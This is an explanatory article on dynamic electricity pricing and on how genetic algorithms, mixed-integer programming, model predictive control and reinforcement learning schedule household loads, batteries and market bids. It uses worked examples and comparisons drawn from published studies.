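# Reinforcement learning and dynamic pricing of electricity: can learned tariffs, controllers and bidding agents be deployed safely?

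## How are electricity prices set, and which decisions can be handed to a learned policy?

Dynamic pricing of electricity means charging a price that changes with conditions on the grid, sometimes between a few set periods of the day and sometimes every five minutes. A changing price creates a stream of small decisions, such as whether to charge a car now or at three in the morning, that few people want to make by hand. Software can learn to make these decisions through reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Training can produce a policy, a rule that turns what the software observes into an action. The possible benefits and harms of a learned policy depend on how the price is set.

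Wholesale electricity prices vary widely. On 3 December 2026 the German price peaked at €994.19 per megawatt-hour (MWh, roughly what a household uses in four months) during a *Dunkelflaute*, a spell of dark and windless weather. The day's average was €558.05, the highest since autumn 2022 (Enkhardt, 2026, *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*). Seven months earlier, prices in several European countries had dropped below −€350, so sellers were paying buyers to take their power.

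### Why the price moves so much

Electricity consumption has to match generation at every instant, or the supply collapses and blackouts follow, as Brown and Glaum explain in *Electricity Markets*, a lecture at TU Berlin. Sellers of most other goods can cover a shortage from stock, but the grid has too little storage in batteries and pumped water. Enkhardt reports that enough short-term storage would have cut the German prices of 3 December considerably. Customers do not make up for the missing storage, because most of them pay the same price at all hours and have no reason to react to the wholesale price.

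Electricity supply increasingly depends on the weather. The average gap between the lowest and highest prices within a day was about five times as large in 2025 as in 2020, according to *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026) by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Solar power lowers midday prices. When the sun goes down, other plants have to take over within a few hours, and gas-fired plants often set the price.

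### How a market clears

Generators tell the market operator how much electricity they will supply and at what price. The operator accepts offers from lowest to highest price until supply meets demand. Every accepted seller receives the price of the last offer needed, called the marginal offer, even if they asked for less. According to ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set in the Wholesale*, all competitive wholesale electricity markets in the US use this design, known as a uniform-price auction.

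In this example, three generators serve a demand of 75 MW that does not react to price. Each has 40 MW of capacity and offers it at its running cost: A (wind) at €5 per MWh, B (an efficient gas plant) at €60, and C (an old gas turbine) at €200. The right-hand column shows the result when B offers only 30 MW.

| | Everything on offer | B holds back 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 40 MW | 40 MW |
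| Output of B | 35 MW | 30 MW |
| Output of C | 0 MW | 5 MW |
| Price | €60 per MWh | €200 per MWh |
| Buyers pay per hour | €4,500 | €15,000 |

Buyers pay €10,500 more for the same electricity. Only €700 of that is real extra cost, from running C instead of B to produce 5 MWh. B, which previously earned nothing above its costs, collects €4,200, and A collects €5,600 without changing anything it does. B would earn even more by offering its last 10 MW at €199, because it would then sell 35 MW at that price. Economists call this ability to raise the price profitably market power.

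In most hours, withholding capacity would not raise the price. With demand at 65 MW, B could hold back the same 10 MW and the price would stay at €60. The auction rewards offers at cost as long as a generator cannot predict that it will be needed, because an offer above cost risks losing the sale, while an offer at cost still earns the higher price if the market clears higher. Staff research at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for Australia's main market, includes the same condition.

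Demand response also weakens market power. It means that customers use less power, or use it at another time, because of a price or a payment. Suppose customers using 6 MW would switch off at any price above €100. When B holds back its 10 MW, they cut their use until 70 MW is enough to meet total demand, and the price rises only to €100.

Supply in real markets can be as tight as in the example. In Greece the price for one evening hour on 4 September 2024 reached €942. ACER estimated that another 650 MWh on offer would have brought it down to €311, as Balkan Green Energy News reported in *ACER asks Greek authorities to probe power market for manipulation* (2025). The headline went too far, as ACER then clarified that it had neither found manipulation nor called for a formal investigation, according to Serbia Energy. Its later analysis attributed the region's price spikes that summer mainly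 to a lack of flexible plants to replace solar power in the evening. A high price alone does not show whether there was manipulation. If B's 10 MW are missing because of a broken turbine, C still runs and the price is still €200.

### Day-ahead prices, real-time prices and price caps

Many regions run this auction twice. In New England, the day-ahead market sets a financially binding price for each hour of the next day. The real-time market then sets a price every five minutes and settles any differences from the schedule. In ISO New England's example, a buyer purchases 100 MWh day-ahead at $52 per MWh but uses 150, so the last 50 are charged at the real-time price of $55 and the total bill is $7,950. A generator that sold 100 MWh at $52 but isn't needed buys them back at $49 and keeps $300 without having run. Traders who own no power plants can also take part, making or losing money on the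 difference between the two prices.

Australia's National Electricity Market has only a real-time auction. According to the AEMC, generators fix ten price levels the evening before but can shift quantities between them, or "rebid", almost until dispatch. The auction sets a new price every five minutes, so bidders compete 288 times a day.

Regulators set a cap and a floor on the price. The Australian cap is A$23,200 per MWh from July 2026 to June 2027, according to AEMC. A second limit, on the sum of prices over seven days, allows about eight hours at that level. A cap has to be high enough to pay for plants that run only a few hours a year, and low enough that a week of high prices does not bankrupt retailers. It also limits how much a generator can earn by withholding supply. AEMC's *2026 RSSR* (2026), a periodic review of these settings, recommends keeping the floor at −A$1,000.

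In the EU, the limits on day-ahead prices adjust automatically. ACER's *Harmonised maximum and minimum clearing prices for single day-ahead coupling* (2026) starts from a cap of €4,000 per MWh and a floor of −€500. The cap rises by €500 if prices pass 70% of it in at least two trading intervals on each of two days within thirty days, and the same test on the negative side lowers the floor by €100. The German spike of December 2026 stayed far below the €2,800 trigger. The floor, however, fell to −€600 from 28 May after the negative prices of 26 April and 1 May, as announced in NEMO Committee's *Harmonised Minimum Clearing Price for SDAC to Be Set to -600 EUR/MWh* (2026). Earlier European data therefore contain no day-ahead prices between those two floors on which to train a policy.

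### What customers pay

Few customers buy at wholesale prices. Instead, a retailer buys electricity for them and sells it under a tariff, or schedule of prices. A flat tariff charges the same for every kilowatt-hour (kWh, a thousandth of an MWh), so the retailer bears the risk of high wholesale prices. A time-of-use tariff divides the day into fixed periods, typically with low prices at night and high prices in the evening, which the retailer sets months in advance. Critical-peak pricing adds a much higher price on a limited number of days, usually with a day's notice. A real-time tariff follows the wholesale price, hourly or at shorter intervals, so the customer bears most of the risk. Some programmes keep the tariff unchanged and pay customers for using less than a baseline, an estimate of what they would otherwise have used.

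Germans call real-time tariffs "dynamic tariffs". *Strompreise in der Dunkelflaute* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that customers who had one faced twelve hours at 90 cents or more per kWh on 3 December, with a peak of €1.35. The wholesale price made up 99 cents of that peak, and network charges and taxes made up the rest. Putting 40 kWh into an electric car during those hours cost at least €36. The day-ahead auction had already fixed these prices, so Jendrischik could publish them the evening before, and a customer, or a charger with the right software, had a night's warning. Customers on a tariff that tracked five-minute real-time prices would have had no such warning.

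### Three decisions for software

Software can take over decisions at three points in this chain. It can run a device, such as a battery, heat pump or car charger, in response to a price that someone else has set. It can set a retailer's tariff. It can also write bids for the wholesale auction. Autobidders already do this, though many forecast prices and then solve an optimisation problem instead of learning by trial and error.

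These three jobs differ in how much the decision affects the price, which determines how far a test can be trusted. A single home battery is too small to move the market, so a developer can replay last year's prices and get a fair idea of what a controller would have earned. This doesn't hold for a hundred thousand identical controllers, which together could move prices. A retailer sets its own price but doesn't know how customers will respond, and records from a flat tariff contain almost no information about that. A large generator's offer shifts the clearing price, as B's did, and its rivals then change their offers. Replaying old prices therefore leaves out the effects that a test of a bidding policy most needs to include. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Deregulated Power Market*, a review of more than 150 works, similarly note that whether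 a bid succeeds depends on its rank among competitors who keep changing their strategies.

### State, action, reward, policy

A battery trading against a changing price illustrates the basic terms of RL. The state is the information available for each decision: the battery's state of charge (how much energy it holds), the time, the current price and perhaps a forecast. The action is how fast to charge or discharge. The reward is the money made in that interval, which is the revenue from energy sold minus the cost of energy bought and an allowance for wear. The policy assigns an action to every state.

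Zhu and colleagues set these pieces out as a Markov decision process, which also needs transition probabilities, the chance of each possible next state given the present state and the action. Part of the transition is determined by the physics of the battery. If a battery loses 5% of the energy on the way in and 5% on the way out, then taking c MWh from the grid and delivering d MWh to it changes the state of charge by 0.95c − d/0.95. A full cycle therefore loses money unless the selling price is at least 11% above the buying price. The other part is the next price, which is uncertain. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. If yesterday's prices help to predict today's, the designer must therefore include them in the state, or the policy cannot use them.

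The aim is to maximise total reward over time, which often means giving up money now. Say the battery has 1 MWh ready to deliver and the price is €100 per MWh. In the next hour the price will be €300 with a probability of 40%, and otherwise €40. Selling now brings €100, while waiting brings 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 40 = €144 on average, so it is better to wait. A conventional controller would reach this decision through model predictive control, which optimises over a forecast, carries out the first step, then optimises again. An RL agent doesn't need to be given the 40%. It tries both actions many times, in a simulator or on past data, and learns that waiting in this state tends to earn more.

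If price spikes become rarer and the chance of €300 falls to 20%, waiting is worth only €92 and the battery should sell. A policy trained only before the change keeps waiting, because its state does not show whether the chance of a spike is now above or below the break-even point of 23%.

When rival bidders are also learning, the transition probabilities an agent faces change as its rivals learn, so the textbook guarantees for a single agent in a fixed environment no longer apply. Zhu and colleagues therefore overstate the case for bidding when they write that RL techniques can address bidding and dispatch problems "perfectly" because these have the Markov property.

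### What "safe" means

A profitable policy can still be unsafe to deploy. A safe policy meets four conditions. First, it operates within physical constraints: the battery's charge and power limits, a tolerable range of room temperatures, and the ratings of cables and transformers. Second, it keeps working when conditions differ from those in training, or at least does little damage when it fails. Third, it does not profit by defeating the purpose of the rules it operates under, even if it complies with their wording. Fourth, it does no harm when combined with other policies that respond to the same prices.

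A policy that passes one of these tests can still fail another. The battery that keeps waiting for a price spike never leaves its permitted range of charge, but it forgoes revenue on evenings when a spike looks likely. Generator B passes the first two tests, since holding back 10 MW breaks no physical limit and the strategy works whenever supply is tight, whatever the weather. But the auction exists to find the cheapest supply, and B earns its €4,200 by preventing that. A thousand 11 kW car chargers on one local network can each stay within its rating and correctly pick the cheapest hour without gaming anything, yet together they draw 11 MW at once on wires planned for people plugging in at different times. Similarly, several bidders that each follow every rule might arrive at high prices without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Conversely, a home battery controller that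 ruins the cells by draining them too far has no effect on anyone else's price.

The tests also need different evidence. An engineer can check physical limits on one device, action by action, and can add a safety layer that corrects a proposed action before the device carries it out. For the whole grid, AEMC's staff worry that self-learning bidders will push the system to the edge of its operating range for profit, but they also note that central dispatch enforces security limits on everything that passes through it. Home devices that merely react to a tariff do not go through central dispatch. Testing for changed conditions takes data that the training set lacked, and a simulator built from the same records will have the same gaps. Judging whether a profitable bid defeats a rule requires knowing the rule's purpose, which is a question for lawyers and economists as much as for programmers.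 A trial with one battery, however long, cannot reveal harm that policies cause only in combination.

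## How do genetic algorithms cut the cost of electricity under changing prices?

Running household devices against a given price is the simplest of the three jobs that software can take over. When a tariff follows the day-ahead auction, the household knows tomorrow's prices by the evening, and the task is to find the cheapest schedule that still gets the washing done. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate schedules and improves it through selection, recombination and random change. It usually produces a schedule for a single day and has to search again the next evening, whereas reinforcement learning produces a policy that the household can reuse.

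### Two loads, six hours

Suppose a house can draw at most 2.5 kW. Load A, a washer-dryer, needs 2 kW for two consecutive hours. Load B, a slow charger, needs 1 kW for any three hours. The table shows the prices and the cheapest schedule.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (pence per kWh) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 25 | 35 |
| Load A (kW) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Load B (kW) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

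A costs 44 pence and B costs 75, for a total of 119 pence. Without the limit, B would run in hours 2, 3 and 4 for 42 pence, and the total would be 86.

The shared limit also makes the problem harder to solve, because without it each load can run in its own cheapest hours. *EnergyBridge* (2026), a benchmark for household energy management, includes a scheduler that tries every option for each appliance in turn and finds the same minimum as a full optimisation. Ahmed, Brownlee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Appliance Scheduling for Solar Energy Management Using Metaheuristic Algorithms*, point out that ten appliances with 24 possible start times each have about 63 trillion joint schedules. But if nothing connects the appliances, 240 checks are enough. A power limit, a shared battery or a solar panel connects them, because what one appliance uses is no longer available to the others.

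### Encoding and scoring a schedule

The algorithm first needs a way to write a schedule as a string of values, called a chromosome. In the example, one number can give A's starting hour and six bits can show whether B is on in each hour, so the best schedule is written 3 110010. *Development and Evaluation of an Online Home Energy Management Strategy* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that plans eight hours ahead in ten-minute steps. A dishwasher's schedule would take 48 on/off values, but the method stores only the starting step. This shortens the search and rules out schedules that stop the machine halfway.

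A fitness function then gives every chromosome a score. For a household it typically looks like this, with a lower score being better:

score = cost of electricity + w₁ × hours of delay + w₂ × squared deviation from the desired temperature + w₃ × load above the limit

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ convert inconvenience into money, so they can change which schedule is best. Suppose the household wants the washer-dryer (A) to start in hour 1 and puts a price on each hour of waiting. If that price is below 8 pence, A should still run in hours 3 and 4. Between 8 and 20 pence, the best schedule runs A in hours 2 and 3 and B in hours 1, 4 and 5, which costs 127 pence but saves an hour of waiting. Above 20 pence, A should start in hour 1, which raises the electricity cost to 147 pence. The peak-load term protects only one house's connection and doesn't stop many homes from moving to the same cheap hour.

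### Selection, crossover and mutation

The first population of schedules is usually random. The algorithm then picks parents, favouring schedules with better scores. *Optimal Load Scheduling Using Genetic Algorithm to Improve the Load Profile* (Iqbal, Rehman and Iqbal, 2021) uses tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best. Many versions also copy a few of the best schedules unchanged into the next generation so that they are not lost.

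Crossover combines two parents. In the table below, it cuts both chromosomes after A's starting hour and swaps the parts that describe B. The score adds a penalty of 50 pence for each hour above the house limit and for each hour that B runs too long or too short.

| Schedule | Chromosome | A runs in hours | B runs in hours | Electricity (pence) | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 3 100011 | 3, 4 | 1, 5, 6 | 134 | 0 | 134 |
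| Parent 2 | 4 110001 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 6 | 159 | 0 | 159 |
| Child 1 | 3 110001 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 6 | 129 | 0 | 129 |
| Child 2 | 4 100011 | 4, 5 | 1, 5, 6 | 164 | 50 | 214 |
| Child 1 after mutation | 3 110010 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 119 | 0 | 119 |

Child 1 inherits A's cheap hours from one parent and B's better hours from the other, and beats both parents. Child 2 gets the remaining hours and will probably drop out at the next selection. A small random mutation then moves one of B's hours from 6 to 5, which reaches the optimum.

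This mutation swaps two hours, so B still runs for three hours. A mutation that flips a single bit would have to switch hour 6 off first, leaving B an hour short with a score of 144. The schedule might be discarded before a second mutation could switch hour 5 on.

Keeping a population of schedules helps because a search that makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements can get stuck. It would stay at the 127-pence schedule, with A in hours 2 and 3 and B in hours 1, 4 and 5, because no single change lowers the score. Moving A an hour later, for instance, makes it collide with B in hour 4. Getting to 119 pence takes two changes at once. Crossover can replace A's start and B's hours in one step, but it isn't guaranteed to, and two runs of the same algorithm can end with different schedules.

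The search stops after a fixed number of generations, or when the best score has stopped improving.

### Keeping to the limits

A penalty discourages a breach but doesn't rule it out, so choosing its size is a safety decision. If the penalty for overloading the house were 15 pence an hour instead of 50, the best score would be 114, from a schedule that runs B in hours 2, 3 and 5 and draws 3 kW in hour 3. That schedule may trip the breaker, even though the algorithm would have worked correctly.

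Designers can also repair schedules that break a rule. *Neural-network-inspired federated coordination for noise-tolerant distributed optimization in cyber-physical demand-side management* gives each of 50 simulated homes a 72-bit chromosome, with 24 hourly bits for heating or cooling and 24 for each of two appliances. After every crossover and mutation, a repair step restores the permitted time windows and running times. A similar step could move B in child 2 from hour 5, where it collides with A, to hour 3, cutting the score from 214 to 149.

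Chen and colleagues' algorithm plans heating and cooling first, then the car, then the laundry and dishwasher, and finally checks the total load against the house's 14 kW limit. If the total exceeds the limit, the algorithm bars the largest load from the overloaded period and searches again. It repeats this until the plan fits, so enforcing the limit does not depend on the size of a penalty.

### What the studies report

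Iqbal and colleagues scheduled six loads over one simulated day with hourly prices. Their algorithm cut the bill by 7.1% compared with an unscheduled day. Adding solar panels raised the reduction to 55.6%. Almost all of the extra saving comes from the solar power, which the calculation treats as free by leaving out the price of the panels.

Chen and colleagues simulated whole years for homes in four US cities with a time-of-use tariff, a car, solar panels and a home battery. The algorithm cut costs by about 5 to 6%, or $160 a year on average, compared with a case in which every appliance started as soon as someone asked for it and the battery stored only surplus solar power. It postponed 42% to 50% of the load that could wait.

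The simulation probably overstates that result for two reasons. First, the car in a mid-sized home uses about 24 MWh a year, which is around two-thirds of the home's consumption and enough to drive some 120,000 km. An ordinary household has much less electricity use to shift. Second, the algorithm uses the home battery more, by 5% in a mid-sized home and 40% in the largest one, and the savings do not account for the extra wear.

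Nakıp, Çopur and colleagues (2023), in *Renewable Energy Management in Smart Home Environment via Forecast Embedded Scheduling*, ran a much larger genetic search. Their simulated home has 12 appliances, solar panels and batteries but no grid connection, so there is no electricity bill to reduce. The score measures how far each appliance's start time is from the one its owner prefers. The algorithm drew 5,000 random schedules and started from the feasible ones. It then kept a population of 200 over 1,000 generations, or about 200,000 candidates for each day.

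The genetic algorithm still did clearly worse than an exact optimiser, and worse than a neural network that Nakıp and colleagues had trained to imitate the optimiser. The network came within 1.3% of the optimum on average. The genetic algorithm needed 4.61 seconds per day, the optimiser 0.15 seconds and the network 0.004 seconds.

Ahmed and colleagues mistakenly criticise this set-up for leaving out the inverter's power limit, but the published formulation includes one. They also object that the battery starts in the same state every day. This objection concerns realism and would not obviously favour one search method over another.

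### Mixed-integer programming

The exact optimiser in such comparisons is usually a mixed-integer program. It describes the problem in equations in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". A solver can prove that its answer is the best without trying every schedule.

In the example, a simplified version of the proof starts by ignoring the rule that B is either on or off. B may then run at half power alongside A, which keeps the total within 2.5 kW. Removing a rule cannot raise the minimum cost, so the result is a lower bound on the cost of every real schedule with A in the same position. The bound is 144.5 pence with A in hours 1 and 2, 122.5 pence with A in hours 4 and 5, and 162 pence with A in hours 5 and 6. Once the solver has found the schedule for 119 pence, it can discard all schedules with A in those positions. With A in hours 2 and 3, the bound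 is only 112 pence, so the solver has to search further, and it finds that the best real schedule there costs 127 pence. The minimum is therefore 119 pence. The genetic algorithm also finds the 119 pence schedule but cannot prove that no schedule is cheaper.

For ordinary appliance scheduling, exact solvers are also fast. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) used one as a benchmark for language models that schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger. The solver took under a second for each day of half-hourly British prices. The three appliances have at most 76,590 joint schedules, so a computer could check them all. A genetic algorithm with the settings of Nakıp and colleagues would evaluate more candidates than there are schedules.

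Genetic algorithms are more useful when the problem does not fit into equations that a solver can handle. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (Ruddick, 2026) recommends them, and similar trial-based searches known as metaheuristics, for problems with too many variables, awkward constraints, or an objective that a computer can evaluate but that cannot be written as an equation. If a building simulator calculates the room temperature, for example, a genetic algorithm needs only the simulator's output. For the same reason, it can search for a retailer's prices using simulated customer reactions, as *A Hybrid Optimization Approach to Demand Response Management for the Smart Grid* (2015) did with 100 households.

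Chen and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because their model has a nonlinear battery and a fan with fixed speeds, but they did not test it against an exact solver. Many such problems can be simplified so that an exact solver can handle them. According to *Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026), engineers often replace a generator's curved fuel-cost function with several straight lines, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear one. The solver can then prove that a schedule is optimal for the simplified model, but the result may be slightly off for the real generator. According to the same survey, genetic methods are well suited to showing trade-offs, because a population can contain a cheap schedule, a reliable one and several in between.

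### Model predictive control and forecasts

Model predictive control can use either a mixed-integer program or a genetic algorithm as its optimiser. Chen and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. The controller plans again after every step, which limits the damage when the forecast is wrong.

Suppose the prices in the example are forecasts and the plan is to run B in hours 1, 2 and 5. After hour 2, a new forecast raises the price in hour 5 from 25 pence to 45. Keeping the original plan would cost 139 pence. A controller that plans again moves B's last hour to hour 6, which reduces the cost to 129 pence.

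*A multi strategy optimization framework using AI digital twins* (Sakthivel, Arivukarasi and colleagues, 2026) shows the effects of both the optimiser and the forecast in a simulated small local grid with solar and wind power and three kinds of storage. The grid cost $868.80 a day to run under simple rules without foresight, $624.40 under a genetic algorithm that planned the whole day in advance, and $609.40 under model predictive control with a six-hour forecast. The electricity price was flat, so the savings came from wasting less renewable power, not from choosing cheap hours.

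The genetic algorithm had little chance to do well. With a population of 30 and 50 generations, it scored about 1,500 candidates to set 72 numbers, and its plan stayed fixed while the other controller kept updating. Each run also took about two minutes, which is fine for a plan made the evening before but would take 40% of every interval in a five-minute market.

The cost of model predictive control rose by 2.3% with forecast errors of 10%, by 5.8% with errors of 20% and by 12.4% with errors of 30%. Even with 30% errors, it would still have cost about a fifth less than the simple rules. A day-ahead plan from a genetic algorithm also depends on forecasts, and it cannot correct for forecast errors during the day.

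How much forecasts matter depends on the tariff. Under the British tariff in the study by Jonah and colleagues, customers know the next day's prices, so only solar output and household demand remain uncertain. Over one archived week, electricity cost £24.62 with an optimiser that used only prices, and £24.10 with one that was also given the home's solar output and other consumption in advance. In a separate test with a language model as the scheduler, errors in the solar forecast raised the daily cost from £4.48 to at most £4.73. Overestimating solar output by 10% cost more than underestimating it by 10%, because the scheduler then moved appliances into hours when the expected power did not arrive.

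Evolutionary search can also produce a reusable control policy, so it doesn't need a new plan every day. Ruddick's method, TreeC, learns decision trees, which are small sets of readable if-then rules for a battery or heat pump. It encodes each tree as a list of numbers. An evolution strategy, a close relative of the genetic algorithm, creates many trees, runs each one through simulated training data, and builds new ones from the best. Ruddick tested TreeC against model predictive control in four emulated homes with real batteries and solar panels, and both did worse than in simulation. TreeC's training data had not been representative enough, and the predictive controller received unreliable measurements.

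### Savings compared with what?

The saving from the genetic algorithm's 119-pence schedule depends on the schedule it is compared with. If both loads start as early as the limit allows, with A first, the cost is 147 pence and the algorithm saves 19%. If a naive rule gives B its cheapest hours first, A has to run in hours 5 and 6, so the cost is 162 pence and the saving is 27%. If the rule places the larger load first, it also finds the 119-pence schedule, and the algorithm saves nothing.

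Jonah and colleagues show the same effect with real prices. In their archived week, starting every appliance immediately cost £72.13, and a timer set to midnight cost £51.27. A rule that picked the cheapest half-hour cost £55.33 because it ignored prices in the remaining hours each appliance needed. The price-only optimiser's schedule cost £24.62, 66% less than starting immediately and 52% less than using the timer. The simulated car takes 44 kWh per charge, so a household that drives less would save less money.

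Most of the saving on electricity comes from planning ahead at all, and the choice of algorithm adds a little. Among the most-cited metaheuristic studies in Ruddick's review, those that compare their method with a household or small grid that shifts no load report savings of 5 to 28%. One that compares its method with other metaheuristics reports 0.5 to 2%. Similarly, in simulations by Sakthivel and colleagues, replacing the rules with the genetic algorithm saved 28%, and replacing the genetic algorithm with model predictive control saved another 2.4%.

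Ruddick finds that most of the work he reviewed does not compare different kinds of method on the same case, and that public benchmarks and competitions are a better source of such comparisons. He simulated electrified Belgian homes using rules, model predictive control and TreeC. The last two, which are more advanced, cut costs most in poorly insulated homes and in those with car chargers or solar panels. For the average home, the savings do not yet justify the cost and effort of installing such a system.

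## How does reinforcement learning control buildings and batteries, and does it beat conventional methods?

Reinforcement learning (RL) does most of its computing during training, so the trained policy can choose an action in milliseconds. Its record against conventional methods is mixed. An optimiser with good forecasts usually matches or beats RL, and the few trials in real buildings have been short.

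### The battery as a decision process

A battery that buys and sells at hourly prices is the standard test case. Let e be the stored energy, p the price, c the energy it takes from the grid in an hour and d the energy it delivers. The Markov decision process then has four parts:

- State: the stored energy e, the price p and the hour, plus any forecast the designer adds.
- Action: an amount c or d, within the power rating and the room or energy left in the battery.
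- Transition: the stored energy becomes e + 0.95c − d/0.95, with the same 5% losses each way as before, and the market sets the next price.
- Reward: p × (d − c) − k × d, where k is the cost of wear per MWh delivered.

*Optimization of Battery Energy Storage System in the Estonian Energy Markets* (Mykhailenko, 2025), a master's thesis written with the utility Eesti Energia, sets k at €10. Energy bought at €30 per MWh must then sell for at least €43.24, which is €33.24 to cover the purchase and losses plus the €10.

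If the operator knows all the prices in advance, scheduling a battery is a linear programme, as *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, and a solver finds the best schedule exactly. RL can at most equal that result. It could do better than the solver only where prices are uncertain or the equations describe the battery badly.

### Q-learning

Charging costs money in the hour it happens, so an algorithm that looked only at the immediate reward would never charge. Q-learning, one of the simplest RL methods, keeps a table with a number for every combination of state and action. The number Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm corrects the entry it has just used:

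new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and "best" means the highest entry among the actions available in s′. The discount factor γ makes later money count slightly less, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction.

Suppose the battery buys 100 kWh at €30 per MWh, so the reward is −3. The table currently gives this action a value of 2. The best action in the next state has a value of 8, which is about what the energy would earn at a price of €99 after losses and wear. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is −3 + 0.95 × 8 = 4.6, and the entry moves a tenth of the way towards it:

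2 + 0.1 × (4.6 − 2) = 2.26

The steps are small because the next price is partly random, and one good evening should not change the table much. Small steps also make learning slow. Suppose the entry for doing nothing in this state is 3. An agent that always picks the highest entry would never charge, so it would never learn that charging is worth 4.6. It has to occasionally try actions that look worse. If every trial gave the same numbers, the entry for charging would pass the entry for doing nothing on the fifth trial.

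### Deep Q-networks and actor-critic methods

A Q-learning table for a battery with 20 charge levels, 24 hours, 30 price bands and five actions has 72,000 entries. Adding a 24-hour price forecast, with only ten bands for each hour, would multiply that by 10^24. Coarser steps shrink the table but make the decisions less precise. Chung, Maharjan and colleagues (2020) give this loss of precision as their reason for avoiding Q-learning in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Load Scheduling in Residential Smart Grids*.

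A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q from the state, so it can estimate values for states that did not occur in training. To keep training stable, the algorithm stores past steps and learns from random samples of them, and it calculates the target (4.6 in the example) with an older copy of the network, which changes slowly. But a DQN still has to compare a finite list of actions. A battery owner who submits 24 hourly quantities at once, with only five levels for each, has about 60 million billion combinations to choose from.

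Actor-critic methods avoid that comparison by training two networks. The actor proposes an action, which can be any number within the limits, and the critic estimates how good it is. The critic's estimate also shows in which direction a change would improve the action, and training moves the actor that way. The common versions differ mainly in how they explore and how they prevent bad updates:

- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) gives one exact action per state and adds random noise during training.
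- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gives probabilities and limits how much one update can change them. With a limit of 20%, raising an action's probability from 30% to more than 36% brings no further credit in that update.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for randomness, so that the agent keeps exploring. It also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic.

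The discount factor has to suit the length of a step. Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, used 15-minute steps. With γ = 0.99, money earned a day later would count for only 38% of its value. If energy bought at 9 cents per kWh could replace 20-cent power a day later, the agent would value it at only 7 cents after losses and would not buy it. They chose γ = 0.999, so that money earned a day later counts for 91% of its value.

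### Learning online and from logged data

An online reinforcement learning agent trains on data produced by its own actions, while an offline agent has only a fixed record of what some other controller did.

Training an agent online from scratch takes too long on real equipment. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained each heating agent on 1.2 million 15-minute steps, or 34 years. Mykhailenko's agents trained on a million simulated days, or more than 2,700 years. Almost all online training therefore takes place in a simulator. A simulator for a small battery is easy to build because the physics is simple and the developer can replay past prices. Houses are harder to simulate because each loses heat at its own rate.

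Offline learning needs no simulator and puts nobody at risk, but it is limited by the recorded data. If a thermostat stayed at 20 °C all winter, the data contain little evidence of how the house behaves at 17 °C. The critic may overrate an action that nobody tried, and without new trials nothing corrects the error. A common compromise is to train on the recorded data first, so that the agent starts out behaving like the old controller, and then let it keep learning during operation.

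### The CityLearn benchmark

Researchers long tested RL on buildings of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. According to NeurIPS's *The CityLearn Challenge 2022*, CityLearn was created to address this problem. It simulates a neighbourhood in which software controls the energy storage of many buildings, using either one agent for all of them or one for each.

*CityLearn* (2020) describes the first competition, which had four groups of nine buildings, each group in a different climate. Entrants trained their agents on one dataset, and the organisers ran the agents on a second and then a third, which guards against policies that have memorised the training year. The 2022 challenge modelled 20 buildings on measured demand, and the 2023 challenge drew over 600 participants and 2,500 submissions, according to its host, AIcrowd.

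The 2020 scores do not show whether RL beats an optimiser, because every entry had to use RL and the organisers divided its result by that of a simple rule-based controller. A score of 0.9 means 10% better than the rules, but the best possible score might have been 0.85 or 0.5. The environment can be used with other methods, and *CityLearn v2* (2024) connects it to model predictive control.

### Simulated contests against optimisers

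Mykhailenko's thesis compares RL with the linear optimiser that Eesti Energia uses. The simulated battery holds 50 MWh and can charge or discharge 26 MWh in an hour, like the one the company opened at Auvere in 2025. Each day the agent commits to a schedule, and it pays a penalty of €50 per MWh for any energy it cannot deliver. Suppose it sells 26 MWh at €100 per MWh but has only 20 MWh to deliver, so it buys the missing 6 MWh at €150 per MWh. After battery wear, it earns €1,500, whereas it would have earned €1,800 by selling only 20 MWh.

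The table shows the average profit over 15 simulated days, taken across four months of the year.

| | Six hours a day | Full 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Linear optimiser | €39,359 | €112,709 |
| DDPG, tuned | €33,633 (85.5%) | €73,102 (65%) |
| DDPG, default settings | €27,006 (69%) | not tested |
| PPO, tuned | €23,830 (60.5%) | not tested |

In these runs, the agents and the optimiser were both given the actual prices. Mykhailenko first tried forecasts, but the agent failed to learn from them. RL's shortfalls of 14.5% and 35% therefore arose on a problem without uncertainty, which a linear programme can solve. The agent learned to buy low and sell high, but it spread its trades over the day instead of concentrating them in the cheapest and most expensive hours. These results do not support the thesis's claim that RL is a viable alternative to the optimiser.

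The tuning took more than 70 training runs of several hours each. One problem was that Mykhailenko first scaled each day's profit relative to the best and worst possible results for that day, so a larger profit could earn a smaller reward (0.79 for €7,500 but 1.57 for €5,500). Dividing every profit by the same constant fixed this and, together with changes to the networks, produced the best results.

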